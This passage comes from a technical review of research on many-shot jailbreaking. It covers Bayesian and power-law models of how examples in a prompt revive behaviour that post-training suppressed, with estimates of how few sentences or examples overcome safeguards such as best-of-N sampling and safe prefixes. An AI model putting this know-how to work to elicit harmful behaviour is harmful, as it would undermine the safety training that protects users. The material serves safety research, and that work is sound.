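- **Mixture.** The model's probabilities for whole texts are a mixture of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component, and the weight of the ill-behaved one is above zero. That weight is called *w* here instead of α, to avoid confusion with the exponent of the power law.
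- **Bad behavior on every prompt.** The ill-behaved component's expected score stays at or below some fixed negative number, whatever text comes before.
- **Distinguishability.** If the ill-behaved component writes a text, each new sentence must on average favor it over the well-behaved component by more than β on the log-odds scale, however long the text already is. In technical terms, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the components stays above β. This β is unrelated to the penalty strength in reinforcement learning.

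The mixture condition is easy to meet in theory, because training text comes from many sources, and one can sort these into two groups and combine the sources within each. The other two conditions are much harder to meet, because the ill-behaved group must stay bad and stay recognizably different from the other group.

The proof follows the same logic as the two-character calculation:

1. The ill-behaved component writes a text of *n* sentences. By distinguishability, the log-likelihood ratio between the components averages more than βn over all such texts.
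2. At least one text must therefore have a log-likelihood ratio above βn. Used as a prompt, it multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by more than e^(βn).
3. After that prompt, the whole model's expected score differs from the ill-behaved component's by at most 2(1 − w)/w times e^(−βn).
4. A large enough *n* makes this difference smaller than any chosen tolerance ε.

The theorem guarantees a suitable prompt with a length, in sentences, of

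$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

If *w* is one in a million, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 3.5, so four sentences are enough. Cutting *w* by another factor of a million adds only 2.8 sentences. Training that weakens a behavior makes *w* smaller, and the required length grows with the logarithm of 1/w. The length becomes infinite only if *w* is zero, meaning training has removed the behavior. Apart from the terms that set the tolerance, the formula is the crossover formula with β as the evidence weight.

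Wolf and colleagues used Llama models from 2023 to estimate that ln(1/w) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20 for behaviors such as disagreeableness. With the same tolerance, those values give prompt lengths of about one to seven sentences, far fewer than the dozens or hundreds of examples in many-shot jailbreaking. Part of the difference is that a whole sentence can provide much more evidence than a single word. At β = 20, a typical sentence from the ill-behaved component is hundreds of millions of times less probable under the well-behaved one. If the well-behaved component gives a callous "yes" 1% of the time, one such answer can move the log-odds by at most 4.6.

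Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to some common safeguards. Generating N answers and keeping the one with the best score adds ln(N)/β to the required length, so a thousand answers add less than 1.4 sentences at β = 5. Another safeguard is to start every prompt with a text that encourages good behavior. Under some further conditions on the components, the required length then grows in proportion to the length of that text, by a factor they estimate at 1.5 to 3.

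When the model writes its own replies in a conversation, the Bayesian account treats each kind reply as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user needs more text to offset it. A many-shot prompt avoids this resistance because the user supplies all the earlier answers.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem allows prompts of any length, but a real context window holds a limited number of sentences, L. The guarantee no longer holds if βL is less than roughly ln(1/w). With β = 5 and L = 1,000, *w* would have to be below e^(−5000), so the window limit would offer no practical protection. With β = 0.01 and the same L, a *w* below about 1 in 22,000 would be enough. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a safeguard, but it helps only if each sentence carries little evidence.

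Training might also make a model discount examples in the prompt. Suppose the well-behaved component assigns some probability to users putting fake callous answers in the prompt. After a few such answers, it would predict the next one quite well while still giving kind answers of its own. Further examples would then provide little evidence for either component over the other, and the distinguishability condition would fail. The theorem still holds if the evidence per sentence fades more slowly than one over the number of sentences. If it fades faster, the total evidence stays finite, and a small enough *w* could keep the behavior suppressed however long the prompt is.

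The most basic doubt is whether a finished assistant is such a mixture. Sorting the training text by source makes sense for a model that reproduces the statistics of that text, but reinforcement learning optimizes a reward instead, so it may not leave a component that behaves badly on every prompt. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components of a real model, so they fine-tuned a separate model to stand in for the ill-behaved component. For Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023, they estimated ln(1/w)/β at about three sentences, close to the length at which the model's behavior actually changed. This agreement is encouraging, but it shows only that the model behaved somewhat like a mixture in these tests.

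### The possible side effect of reinforcement learning

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowers *w* but raises β. Using their stand-in method, they estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat version of Llama 2 13B than for the pretrained version, on both behaviors they tested. If the conjecture is right, training makes the bad behavior rarer but also makes each example of it stronger evidence that the speaker is not the assistant.

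The two-character law shows how this could happen. In the middle row of the table, the prior odds are 1 to 10,000 and the crossover comes at 42 examples. Suppose further training cuts the assistant's own rate of callous answers, P₋, from 0.01 to 0.0001 and changes nothing else. With no examples in the prompt, callous answers become more than fifty times rarer. But an assistant that almost never gives callous answers is a much worse explanation for a prompt full of them, so the likelihood ratio rises from 81 to 8,100 and the crossover falls to about 20 examples.

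The evidence for the conjecture is thin. It comes from one pair of models and two behaviors, and the two models were given prompts in different formats. Wolf and colleagues estimate β from the slope of a curve that their theory only bounds from above, and they leave the question open. Still, the possible effect is large enough to matter. If training cut *w* from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, ln(1/w) would triple, but if β also rose fivefold, ln(1/w)/β would fall by 40%.

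## Predicting the crossover point

The linear crossover formula gives every example the same weight. Bigelow and colleagues instead assumed that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, and tested whether the resulting formula predicts where a model switches from the assistant's answers to a callous character's. They also shifted the starting log-odds by editing the model's internal state, which gave them many crossover points to predict for each model and trait. Their study first appeared in November 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published it in 2026.

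### Activation steering

As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer without changing the weights or the prompt.

To build the vector for a trait, Bigelow and colleagues ran the model on yes/no questions, once followed by the answer that matches the trait and once by the opposite answer. They averaged the activations at the last token in each case, then subtracted the average for the opposite answers from the average for the matching ones. Adding *m* times this vector pushes the model toward the trait if *m* is positive and away from it if *m* is negative.

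Their central claim is that steering changes the prior of the trait's persona, while examples add evidence for it. Both should then simply add up on the log-odds scale:

$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

In this formula, *o* is the odds of the trait's persona against everything else, and N is the number of examples. The term *b* is the log prior odds without steering, which is negative for a suppressed behavior, and *a* is how much one unit of steering changes the log-odds. The first example adds γ to the log-odds. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly later examples lose weight. When α = 0, the log-odds are linear in N.

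The standard logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−log o)), turns the log-odds into a probability. (Some of the paper's intermediate equations have inconsistent signs, so the formulas here follow its final model.) Bigelow and colleagues take this as the probability of the trait-matching answer, which in effect assumes that the persona always gives that answer and the assistant never does. Unlike the two-character law, this simpler model doesn't account for the assistant sometimes giving the trait-matching answer, so if a real assistant does, the fitted *b* will partly reflect that.

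### Why a low prior protects more

Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If *am* + *b* is already zero or more, the trait-matching answer is at least as likely as the other one without any examples.

Take γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering. The evidence is then the square root of the number of examples, and N* is the square of the starting deficit *b*. With prior odds of 1 to 100, *b* is −4.6 and the crossover comes at about 21 examples, as in the linear case. With lower priors the two cases separate:

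| Prior odds | N* if each example adds 0.22 | N* if γ = 1 and α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 42 | 85 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 63 | 191 |

In the right-hand column, the first example adds 1 to the log-odds, the 21st about 0.11 and the 85th about 0.05. A lower prior leaves a larger deficit, and later examples, which each add less, must cover the difference. Doubling the deficit multiplies N* by 2 to the power 1/(1 − α), which is 4 for α = 0.5 and 32 for α = 0.8. A lower prior still protects far less than in the continuous version of the Bayesian account, where making a behavior a hundred times rarer multiplied the number of examples needed by about a hundred.

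For the same reason, a given amount of steering moves the crossover point by more examples when the prior is low. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the crossover point falls by 14 examples, to 7, in the top row and by 51, to 140, in the bottom row.

A lower prior also makes the return more abrupt relative to the length of the prompt. In the top row, the probability rises from 25% to 75% between about 12 and 33 examples, a 2.6-fold increase in length. In the bottom row, the same rise takes a 1.4-fold increase, from about 162 to 222 examples. At 64 examples, the probability in the bottom row is only 0.3%, so a tester who stopped there would see almost no sign of the behavior's return near 200.

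### Where the slower growth comes from

Bigelow and colleagues derive N^(1−α) from the power law. If the NLL of the nth answer is A/n^α above its floor, the excess over the first N answers adds up to about A N^(1−α)/(1 − α). They treat this total as the amount of evidence the model has effectively absorbed. The idea comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which used it to describe how much a network learns from each update during training.

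The argument for applying it to prompts is loose, because the resulting curve is no longer a power law. Once the trait's persona is much more probable than the alternatives, the model's NLL falls roughly as exp(−γN^(1−α)), which is eventually faster than any power of N. The case for the formula therefore depends on how well it fits the data.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) interpret α more intuitively, as reflecting diminishing returns from correlated observations. Fifty questions about callousness overlap considerably, so the fiftieth adds less evidence than the first. They fitted the same kind of curve to a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it read random walks through words arranged in a grid or a ring. The model needed more text to commit to the grid than to the ring, which they attribute to a lower prior for more complex structures. But they tested only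 two structures, so another difference between the two could also explain the result.

A separate experiment suggests that the slowdown varies between models. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed models a record of coin tosses, added new tosses, and calculated how many new tosses the old record was worth. To an ideal observer, a record of 64 tosses is worth 64. In Llama 3.1 8B it was worth 17, hardly more than a record of 32. In Qwen3.8 27B, records of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tosses were worth 2.5, 4.3, 8.6 and 21, so their weight grew roughly in proportion to their length. Coin tosses are very different from personality questions, but a single value of α is unlikely to suit every model.

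Evidence can also grow slowly because a model discounts earlier examples. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) describes in-context learning as Bayesian updating in which the model discounts its current belief before each new observation. With two hypotheses, this multiplies the existing log-odds by a fixed factor before each new example is added. If the factor is 0.95 and each example adds 0.22, the three priors in the table give crossover points of only 14, 22 and 28. A low prior delays the crossover less here than in the linear case because the prior is discounted too. The extra delay in the right-hand column of the table therefore depends on later examples losing weight while the prior keeps its full strength.

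### Tests on five traits

Bigelow and colleagues used yes/no questions about psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The last two are not necessarily harmful, but post-training also suppresses them. The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model.

For each trait, the researchers used 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and averaged the probability of the trait-matching answer over 100 random prompts of each length. They repeated this at 29 steering magnitudes, which gave 725 averages for each trait and model, and fitted *a*, *b*, γ and α to them. Steering toward the trait shifted the whole learning curve toward fewer examples, and steering away shifted it toward more, as the formula predicts.

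To test the fit, they left out neighboring steering magnitudes, usually three at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The correlations between predicted and measured values were high in all three of the smaller models:

| Model | Probability of the trait-matching answer | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
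| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

An appendix reports a correlation of 0.98 for the probabilities in Llama 3.1 70B, the only model above 10 billion parameters. The formula also worked on the sentiment task with swapped labels (0.96). It did less well on openness (0.87), a trait the assistant already tends to show.

These figures are impressive for a formula with four parameters, but a correlation does not measure how far off the predictions are. If every predicted crossover point were twice the measured one, the correlation would still be perfect. The crossover results are stronger evidence than the results for the probabilities, where a high correlation is fairly easy to get because many of the averages lie on a long plateau near 1. Bigelow and colleagues gave those points less weight in the fit for this reason.

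The test also held out steering magnitudes rather than prompt lengths. Every fit included results for the full range of 0 to 128 examples at other magnitudes, so the study does not show that measurements on short prompts can predict a crossover on long ones. Such predictions could easily be wrong. For example, the curve with prior odds of 1 to 10,000, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 crosses at 85 examples. A second curve with *b* = −10.52, γ = 2.31 and α = 0.7 stays within 0.2 of it on the log-odds scale from 1 to 16 examples, but crosses at about 156.

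### Where the formula stops working

Like the averaged learning curves discussed earlier, the formula describes averages over many prompts, so a single conversation may switch well before or after the predicted point. Bigelow and colleagues compare this with findings that groups of people can reason near-optimally on average even when individuals do not.

It also allows only two possibilities, the trait or its absence, although a model can presumably shift among many characters. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied a richer case in *Stories in Space*. After each sentence of a story, they asked a model how happy, sad or frightening the story was, and its ratings moved along smooth paths in a space of few dimensions. They found no simple formula for how fast the ratings moved, because the amount of evidence varies enormously from one text to another.

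In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the log-odds in proportion to *m* only when *m* was between about −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic traits. Much larger vectors pushed the answers toward an even split between yes and no, even when the prompt contained many examples. In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the traits nonlinearly, or that their method of building the vectors may have failed on it.

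Two related papers make a breakdown at large steering magnitudes less surprising. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.2 represents its estimates of a distribution's mean and spread along curved surfaces, which a long step in a straight line would leave. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyzed a simplified network mathematically and found that as steering grows, the total probability of words related to the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve, but most individual words become more likely only up to a point and then less likely.

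### A changed prior or a shared direction

Additivity is good evidence that steering and examples contribute separately to the log-odds. It is much weaker evidence that steering changes a prior, because any contribution that does not depend on the number of examples would fit the formula equally well.

Bigelow and colleagues assume in their derivation that a trait corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the log-odds of the trait rise in proportion to how far the activations lie along it. Adding *m* times the steering vector then adds *am* to the log-odds, where *a* is a constant. They call this a change of prior because it is the same whatever the prompt contains. But if examples in the prompt also move the activations along that direction, the two effects would add up even if nothing inside the network corresponded to a prior. The S-shaped response to steering does not show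 that steering changes a prior either, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the same shape without treating steering that way.

Steering may instead just bias the final answer. The even mix of "yes" and "no" answers rules out a simple preference for one word, but a bias toward whichever answer fits the trait would still produce the same formula.

A behavior whose probability levels off well below 100% could distinguish the two explanations. In the earlier two-character example, the probability of a callous answer stayed between 1% and 81%. Changing the prior moves the crossover point but leaves those limits unchanged. A bias that adds 2 to the log-odds of the callous answer would raise them to about 7% and 97%. The five traits cannot provide this test because their probabilities reach nearly 100%.

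Other experiments provide some evidence against the idea that steering changes a model's prior. Li and colleagues steered models toward a belief about a coin and then showed them more tosses. When they added the steering vector at every token, the shift in the log-odds stayed constant as new tosses accumulated in Llama 3.1 8B, as the formula requires, but grew in Qwen3.8 27B. When they added the vector only once, at the end of the first record of tosses, sixteen new tosses almost erased its effect in Llama 3.1 8B, while a natural record with the same initial effect kept 42% of it. The constant shift in Llama may therefore come from adding the vector again at every token rather than from a belief the model carries forward. Qwen3.8 27B did retain the effect of the single addition, so this result also varies between models.

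Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that in two models given simple language tasks, the steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical change that correct examples caused at the same layer. Vectors the same size as that change had almost no effect. Steering can therefore work without recreating the state that a model reaches by reading examples.

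The evidence for a single shared direction is mixed. Narcissism responded less than the other traits to both steering and examples, which would make sense if both act through the same internal representation. But when Bigelow and colleagues rebuilt their psychopathy vector with one example already in the prompt, its similarity to the original dropped sharply. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) dispute the unified account in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They found that as examples accumulate, a small model's activations move further from the steered state, even while its behavior becomes more like the steered model's.

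The formula can still predict a crossover, which depends only on the total log-odds. But the fitted *b* is, strictly speaking, the starting log-odds of an answer, and treating it as the model's prior for a persona requires further evidence.

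## Does post-training lower the prior or remove the knowledge?

Arora and colleagues began with small networks trained on artificial data, because it is easier to check whether a fitted starting point reflects a model's prior when the true prior is known. They suppressed part of what these networks had learned and watched which parameters of their Bayesian law changed. They then fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, and concluded that alignment merely lowers the prior of harmful behavior. Some of the values in their appendix are hard to reconcile with the claim that only the prior changes.

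### Small networks with a known prior

The artificial data came from the test language of Xie and colleagues, which has five sources. Each source is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at each step. All five were equally common in the training data, so a network that had learned this perfectly would start every text with a prior of 0.2 on each.

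The networks used the GPT-2 design, with 1 to 16 layers and 8 million to 114 million parameters. Each test prompt was a series of short sequences, 3 to 10 symbols long, all from one source. For every sequence, the researchers recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct last symbol. This probability rises as the earlier sequences reveal the source. Each sequence corresponds to an example, and the source corresponds to a persona.

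The fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform, as they should be after pretraining on an equal mix of sources. The efficiency coefficient K rose with the number of layers and with sequence length, the latter as expected, since longer sequences carry more information. These results are reassuring, but recovering uniform priors is a fairly easy test, because an uninformative estimate might also land near 0.2 for every source. Pretraining on an unequal mix would have been a harder test.

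### Fitting a curve and predicting it

Arora and colleagues compared their law with a power law, a bounded power law that stays finite at zero examples, and a logistic function of the log of the number of examples. They measured error as the root-mean-square difference between predicted and measured probabilities, divided by the average measured probability.

| Law | Parameters for five sources | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when predicting from the first 5% |
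|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, simplified | 16 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Bayesian, full | 31 | 0.027 | 0.182 |
| Power law | 15 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Bounded power law | 20 | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

All the laws fit the complete curves about equally well, so a good fit is not evidence that a network is Bayesian. The laws differ much more in how well they predict. The full Bayesian law, which has a separate parameter for how probable each source's symbols are under every other source, predicted worst. The simplified version assumes that all four wrong sources predict a given prompt equally badly, so its success depends as much on this simplification as on Bayes' rule.

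The advantage also shrinks quickly as predictions use more of the curve. In a first round of experiments, the simplified Bayesian law had an average error of 0.048 when predicting from the first 5% of the curve, compared with 0.073 for the power law. From the first 20%, the errors were 0.036 and 0.040, and from the first half, both were 0.030.

### What each kind of change would look like

Post-training could alter any parameter of the law. The two-character example from earlier shows how the effect would depend on which one changes. The example starts with P₊ = 0.81 for the callous character, P₋ = 0.01 for the assistant, K = 0.05 and prior odds of 1 to 100. The columns on the right give the probability of a callous answer after each stated number of examples.

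| Change | Crossover point | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 0.018 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Prior odds cut to 1 to 10,000 | 42 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| K halved to 0.025 | 42 | 0.018 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| P₊ cut to 0.40 | 25 | 0.014 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Cutting the prior odds a hundredfold and halving K give the same crossover point, so the crossover alone can't distinguish them, although the behavior returns more abruptly after a cut in the prior. Only lowering P₊, the closest thing in this account to the model's knowledge of the behavior, leaves a reduction that no number of examples can overcome.

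### Supervised fine-tuning on one source

To imitate safety training, Arora and colleagues continued training each network on text from only one of the five sources, which stands for the assistant. The data sets ranged from 1% to 100% of the number of examples used in pretraining. They refitted the law for each network and each amount of data.

Nearly all of the prior jumped to the favored source once the amount of data passed a threshold. Under lighter training, the probabilities that the networks eventually reached on each source's prompts, which correspond to P₊, stayed high, and the networks could still recognize and continue the other four sources after enough sequences despite the shifted prior. Heavier training also lowered P₊ for those four, so they returned only partially.

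The same method can therefore lower the prior or remove the knowledge, depending on how much of it a developer applies. The heaviest fine-tuning was far from ordinary practice, though, because the largest data sets matched pretraining in size and nothing in them required a network to retain the other four sources. Arora and colleagues suggest that real instruction tuning may leave knowledge intact because it uses so little compute compared with pretraining. If so, post-training could remove knowledge from models whose developers devote a larger share of their compute to it.

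### Preference optimization

Direct preference optimization had a different effect. The preferred text came from the favored source and the rejected text from one of the other four. Even small amounts of data suppressed those four sources so thoroughly that examples in the prompt could not bring them back. With more training, the probability of the favored source's text fell too, and eventually the learning curve collapsed.

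A known weakness of the method is that its training objective can improve while both answers become less likely, because it rewards only the ratio between their probabilities. For example, if the preferred answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the rejected answer's falls from 0.5 to 0.0005, the ratio rises from 1 to 100.

Every law fitted these networks worse, with average errors of about 0.084, compared with 0.069 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.027 before any post-training. In the first round of experiments, the power law's average error was nearly 30,000. That figure is less meaningful than it looks, because the error measure divides by the average measured probability, which had fallen almost to zero in some networks. A single 16-layer network accounts for 98% of the average error.

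Post-training can thus do more than lower a prior, but in these experiments preference optimization did so by damaging the network in general. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, found a similar trade-off in larger models. They first trained models to follow planted hints toward wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, then tried to suppress this behavior with several methods, including gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. In Qwen3 4B, gradient ascent cut the rate at which hints misled the model from 72% to 0.6%. But the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, so it had hardly learned to ignore the hints.

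A model may still have knowledge that examples in the prompt fail to restore. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes 9-billion-parameter models that no longer reasoned before answering because of a later stage of training. In a model that had trained repeatedly on the same solutions, urging it to continue did not restore the reasoning, but a few training updates on worked solutions to new problems did. The disfavored sources in the synthetic experiments may likewise have survived in the weights in a form that prompting could not bring out.

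He and colleagues used further training in this way to test how durable each kind of suppression was. Supervised fine-tuning often left the habit easy to revive. In most settings, the most durable suppression came from a form of reinforcement learning that starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. The exceptions included the hint-following habit in Qwen3 4B, where supervised fine-tuning held up better under heavy retraining on the original bad data. How deeply post-training suppresses a behavior therefore depends on the method, the model and the behavior.

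### Seven instruct models

Arora and colleagues next fitted the laws to seven instruct models from the Gemma and Llama families, all from 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The test sets were true/false statements, logic questions, questions about three personality traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), and harmful requests from HarmBench. For each model and test set, they built 50 prompts, each with as many examples as fit in the context window. They discarded the last tenth of each prompt because many models did worse near the end of their window.

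The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the simplified Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the simple power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law's lead over the simple power law comes entirely from one combination of model and test set, Gemma 7B on HarmBench, where its error was 0.42 and the simple power law's was 0.63. Without that combination, both laws average 0.156.

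HarmBench also contributes nearly two thirds of the Bayesian law's total error. The law fit Llama 3.1 8B and 405B very well on the personality questions, with errors between 0.008 and 0.024. On HarmBench, its errors ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B. An error above 1 means the typical miss was larger than the average probability being predicted. The fitted parameters for the personality questions are therefore much more trustworthy than those for harmful requests.

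### Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training

The last experiment compares the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The instruct model had lower fitted priors for all three personality traits and for harmful compliance, but the posteriors still rose as examples accumulated and leveled off near certainty. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that real instruction tuning changes the prior over tasks but leaves knowledge of them intact.

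The posterior's rise is much weaker evidence than it seems, because it follows from the formula. The researchers fitted the simplified law with the requirement that the right source predict the examples better than the wrong ones, so any prior above zero and any positive K eventually produce a posterior of one. Models can still differ in how many examples this takes and in how probable the behavior is afterwards (the ceiling P₊).

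Both K and the ceiling changed between the two versions. Each personality set has two ceilings, presumably one for answers that match the trait and one for the opposite answers.

| Test set | K, base | K, instruct | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 and 0.63 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62 and 0.61 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
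| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62 and 0.53 | 1.00 and 0.98 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| True/false statements | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Logic questions | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

On the personality questions, the instruct model's ceilings are close to 1. The model can clearly still answer consistently like a psychopath after post-training, and this is the best-supported part of the conclusion. But the base model's ceilings are only about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Taken literally, this would mean that post-training made the model much better at displaying these traits once the prompt contains enough examples.

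A more mundane explanation is that the base model handled the long prompts badly. Its performance got worse as the number of examples grew, whereas the Bayesian law predicts performance that can only rise or stay level when the examples favor the right source. If so, the fitted ceiling falls between the high and low parts of the curve, and the base model's K and prior, which are the baseline for the whole comparison, are also unreliable.

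If the likelihood ratio stayed the same, the instruct model's lower K on the personality questions means each example had less effect. Suppose P₋, the assistant's own rate of psychopathic answers, is 0.01 in both versions. The evidence weight would be 0.64 in the base model and 0.29 in the instruct model, so with equal priors the instruct model would need 2.2 times as many examples. But post-training probably lowers P₋ too, which raises the likelihood ratio. If the instruct model's rate were about 1 in 22,000 and the base model's were still 0.01, the two evidence weights would be equal. So we can't tell from the fit whether the instruct model needs more examples because of its prior or because each example has less effect.

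The results for harmful requests fit the conclusion worst. Their ceiling fell from 0.85 to 0.39, and in the synthetic experiments such a fall counted as a loss of knowledge. Post-training could have partly removed the ability to comply. Orgad and colleagues' harmfulness scores for the same instruct model also stopped rising at a middling level. But the ceiling here is based on the probability of specific prewritten responses, so it would also fall if the instruct model complied in its own words. The law also fits this test set worst, which makes both explanations uncertain.

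The comparison shows that post-training left the personality behaviors available to the instruct model, though it may have changed more than the prior. The comparison covers only one pair of same-sized models from 2024, and a harmful behavior could well respond differently from a yes/no answer about personality.

### Knowledge a model keeps but uses differently

Post-training can also change how a model uses what it knows. *Represented but misread* separates these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that distinguishes a judge's general tendency to give one answer from the judge's sensitivity, or how well the answers separate the two kinds of case. A lower prior resembles a shift in the general tendency, while a change in how much each example counts is closer to a change in sensitivity.

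The study had six base models and their post-trained versions judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity by a further 0.34 standard deviations on average. Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether negated statements were true. Every model's internal states distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this.

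The prompts in this experiment also stated how common AI-written texts were. When this stated prior changes, an ideal Bayesian judge would shift its log-odds by the same amount as the prior log-odds. Base models shifted by less than this, and most post-trained models shifted by more. A prior stated in the prompt may work differently from a model's own expectation about who is speaking, but the result shows that post-training can change how strongly a model responds to information in its prompt.

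*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) provides more direct evidence from the same pair of Llama models that Arora and colleagues compared. It examined how these models respond when a prompt contains somebody's opinion about the right answer. Post-training left the parts of the network that retrieve the answer almost unchanged but strengthened the parts that carry the opinion. The mechanism already existed in the base model. If something similar happens with examples of a persona, K or the likelihood ratio should change even when the knowledge of that persona doesn't.

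### Larger models and the amount of training

In the synthetic experiments, larger networks needed more supervised fine-tuning before the prior jumped to the favored source and before their knowledge of the other sources began to fade. Preference optimization showed the same trend more weakly. This is why Arora and colleagues first described supervised fine-tuning as more superficial in larger models.

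They later found that this comparison was flawed because it trained every network for the same number of steps, which left the small ones undertrained. When they gave all sizes the same amount of compute, the three-layer network's loss on new text fell from 1.38 to 1.34, while the 16-layer network's loss barely changed. They say the original design overstated the effects of scale. The largest of these networks is also thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, so the trend is at most weak evidence about models of that size.

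Experiments on real language models offer some support. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining because the pretraining data vastly outweigh the alignment data. This tendency grew stronger with model size and with the amount of pretraining data, although the paper leaves the exact relationship to size for later work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes these results as showing that further training made larger models lose their alignment faster at first and more slowly later. These experiments tested how easily training reverses alignment, whereas the synthetic experiments measured how much training it takes to suppress a behavior.

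The timing of the suppression also seems to matter. *DETER* (2026) suppressed medical knowledge in models during pretraining, then measured how much medical text it took to restore their predictions to the level of an unsuppressed model. Undoing the suppression took more text than undoing an unlearning method applied after pretraining, and the gap grew with model size. The compute needed to reverse the suppression rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models also seemed ready for this kind of suppression earlier in pretraining. As models get larger, they may therefore become easier to shape during pretraining and harder to change permanently afterward.

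## What fine-tuning does to the height and slope of the curve

Arora and colleagues compared a base model with its instruct version, the two ends of post-training. Anil and colleagues tracked the power law during the training to see whether training raises the curve or flattens it. With a higher intercept, the behavior takes more examples to return, while a slope near zero means that further examples hardly bring it back at all.

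Halving α delays the suppressed behavior's return far more than doubling C. On the earlier curve with C = 10, α = 0.5 and no floor, the suppressed answer to a yes/no question reaches a probability of one half after 208 examples. Doubling C raises that to 833. Halving α raises it to about 43,000, too many to fit in a million-token window if each question takes 30 tokens. Lowering α to 0.1 raises it to about 390 billion, so fine-tuning can effectively remove the behavior without reducing the slope to zero.

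Training that raises only the height of the curve also has difficulty keeping up with longer context windows. The largest windows grew about 250-fold between the start of 2023 and spring 2024. With α = 0.5, training would have had to raise C about 16-fold over the same period to keep the behavior from returning within the window.

### Checkpoints during ordinary post-training

Anil and colleagues tested checkpoints of an Anthropic model on the insult questions during supervised learning, and on both insults and deception requests during reinforcement learning. In each case the curve moved up while its slope stayed about the same. (One caption describes the intercept as decreasing, but it rises on the NLL axis, as the main text states.) More ordinary training would therefore make the behavior rarer in short prompts, but examples could still bring it back. The researchers say this might be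 enough for models with limited context windows, but they doubt it would last because other techniques can lower the intercept again.

Reinforcement learning might raise the intercept for a reason unrelated to safety. It tends to make a model more confident in its most likely wordings, which lowers the probability of any text written in advance. Software divides the model's raw scores by the sampling temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. If overconfidence explained the rise, a higher temperature should undo it. The researchers tried six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9 on Claude 2.0, and the best of them, 1.3, lowered the insult curve by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

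Yes/no questions avoid this problem. Changing the temperature divides the log-odds between "yes" and "no" by a constant, so they still cross zero at the same point.

A second ambiguity is harder to rule out. A higher floor, K, which would suggest removal, could be mistaken for a higher intercept, which suggests delay. In the supervised experiment, all the insult curves lay between roughly 100 and 120 on the NLL axis, so neither the training nor some 30 examples moved them very far. Suppose a curve falls from 120 to 110 as examples accumulate, and training then adds 30 to K. The new curve falls from 150 to 140, and its slope on logarithmic axes is only about a fifth flatter, which is difficult to see in a plot without error bars. Anil and colleagues report no significant shift in K, but a floor is hard to estimate from a curve that is still falling.

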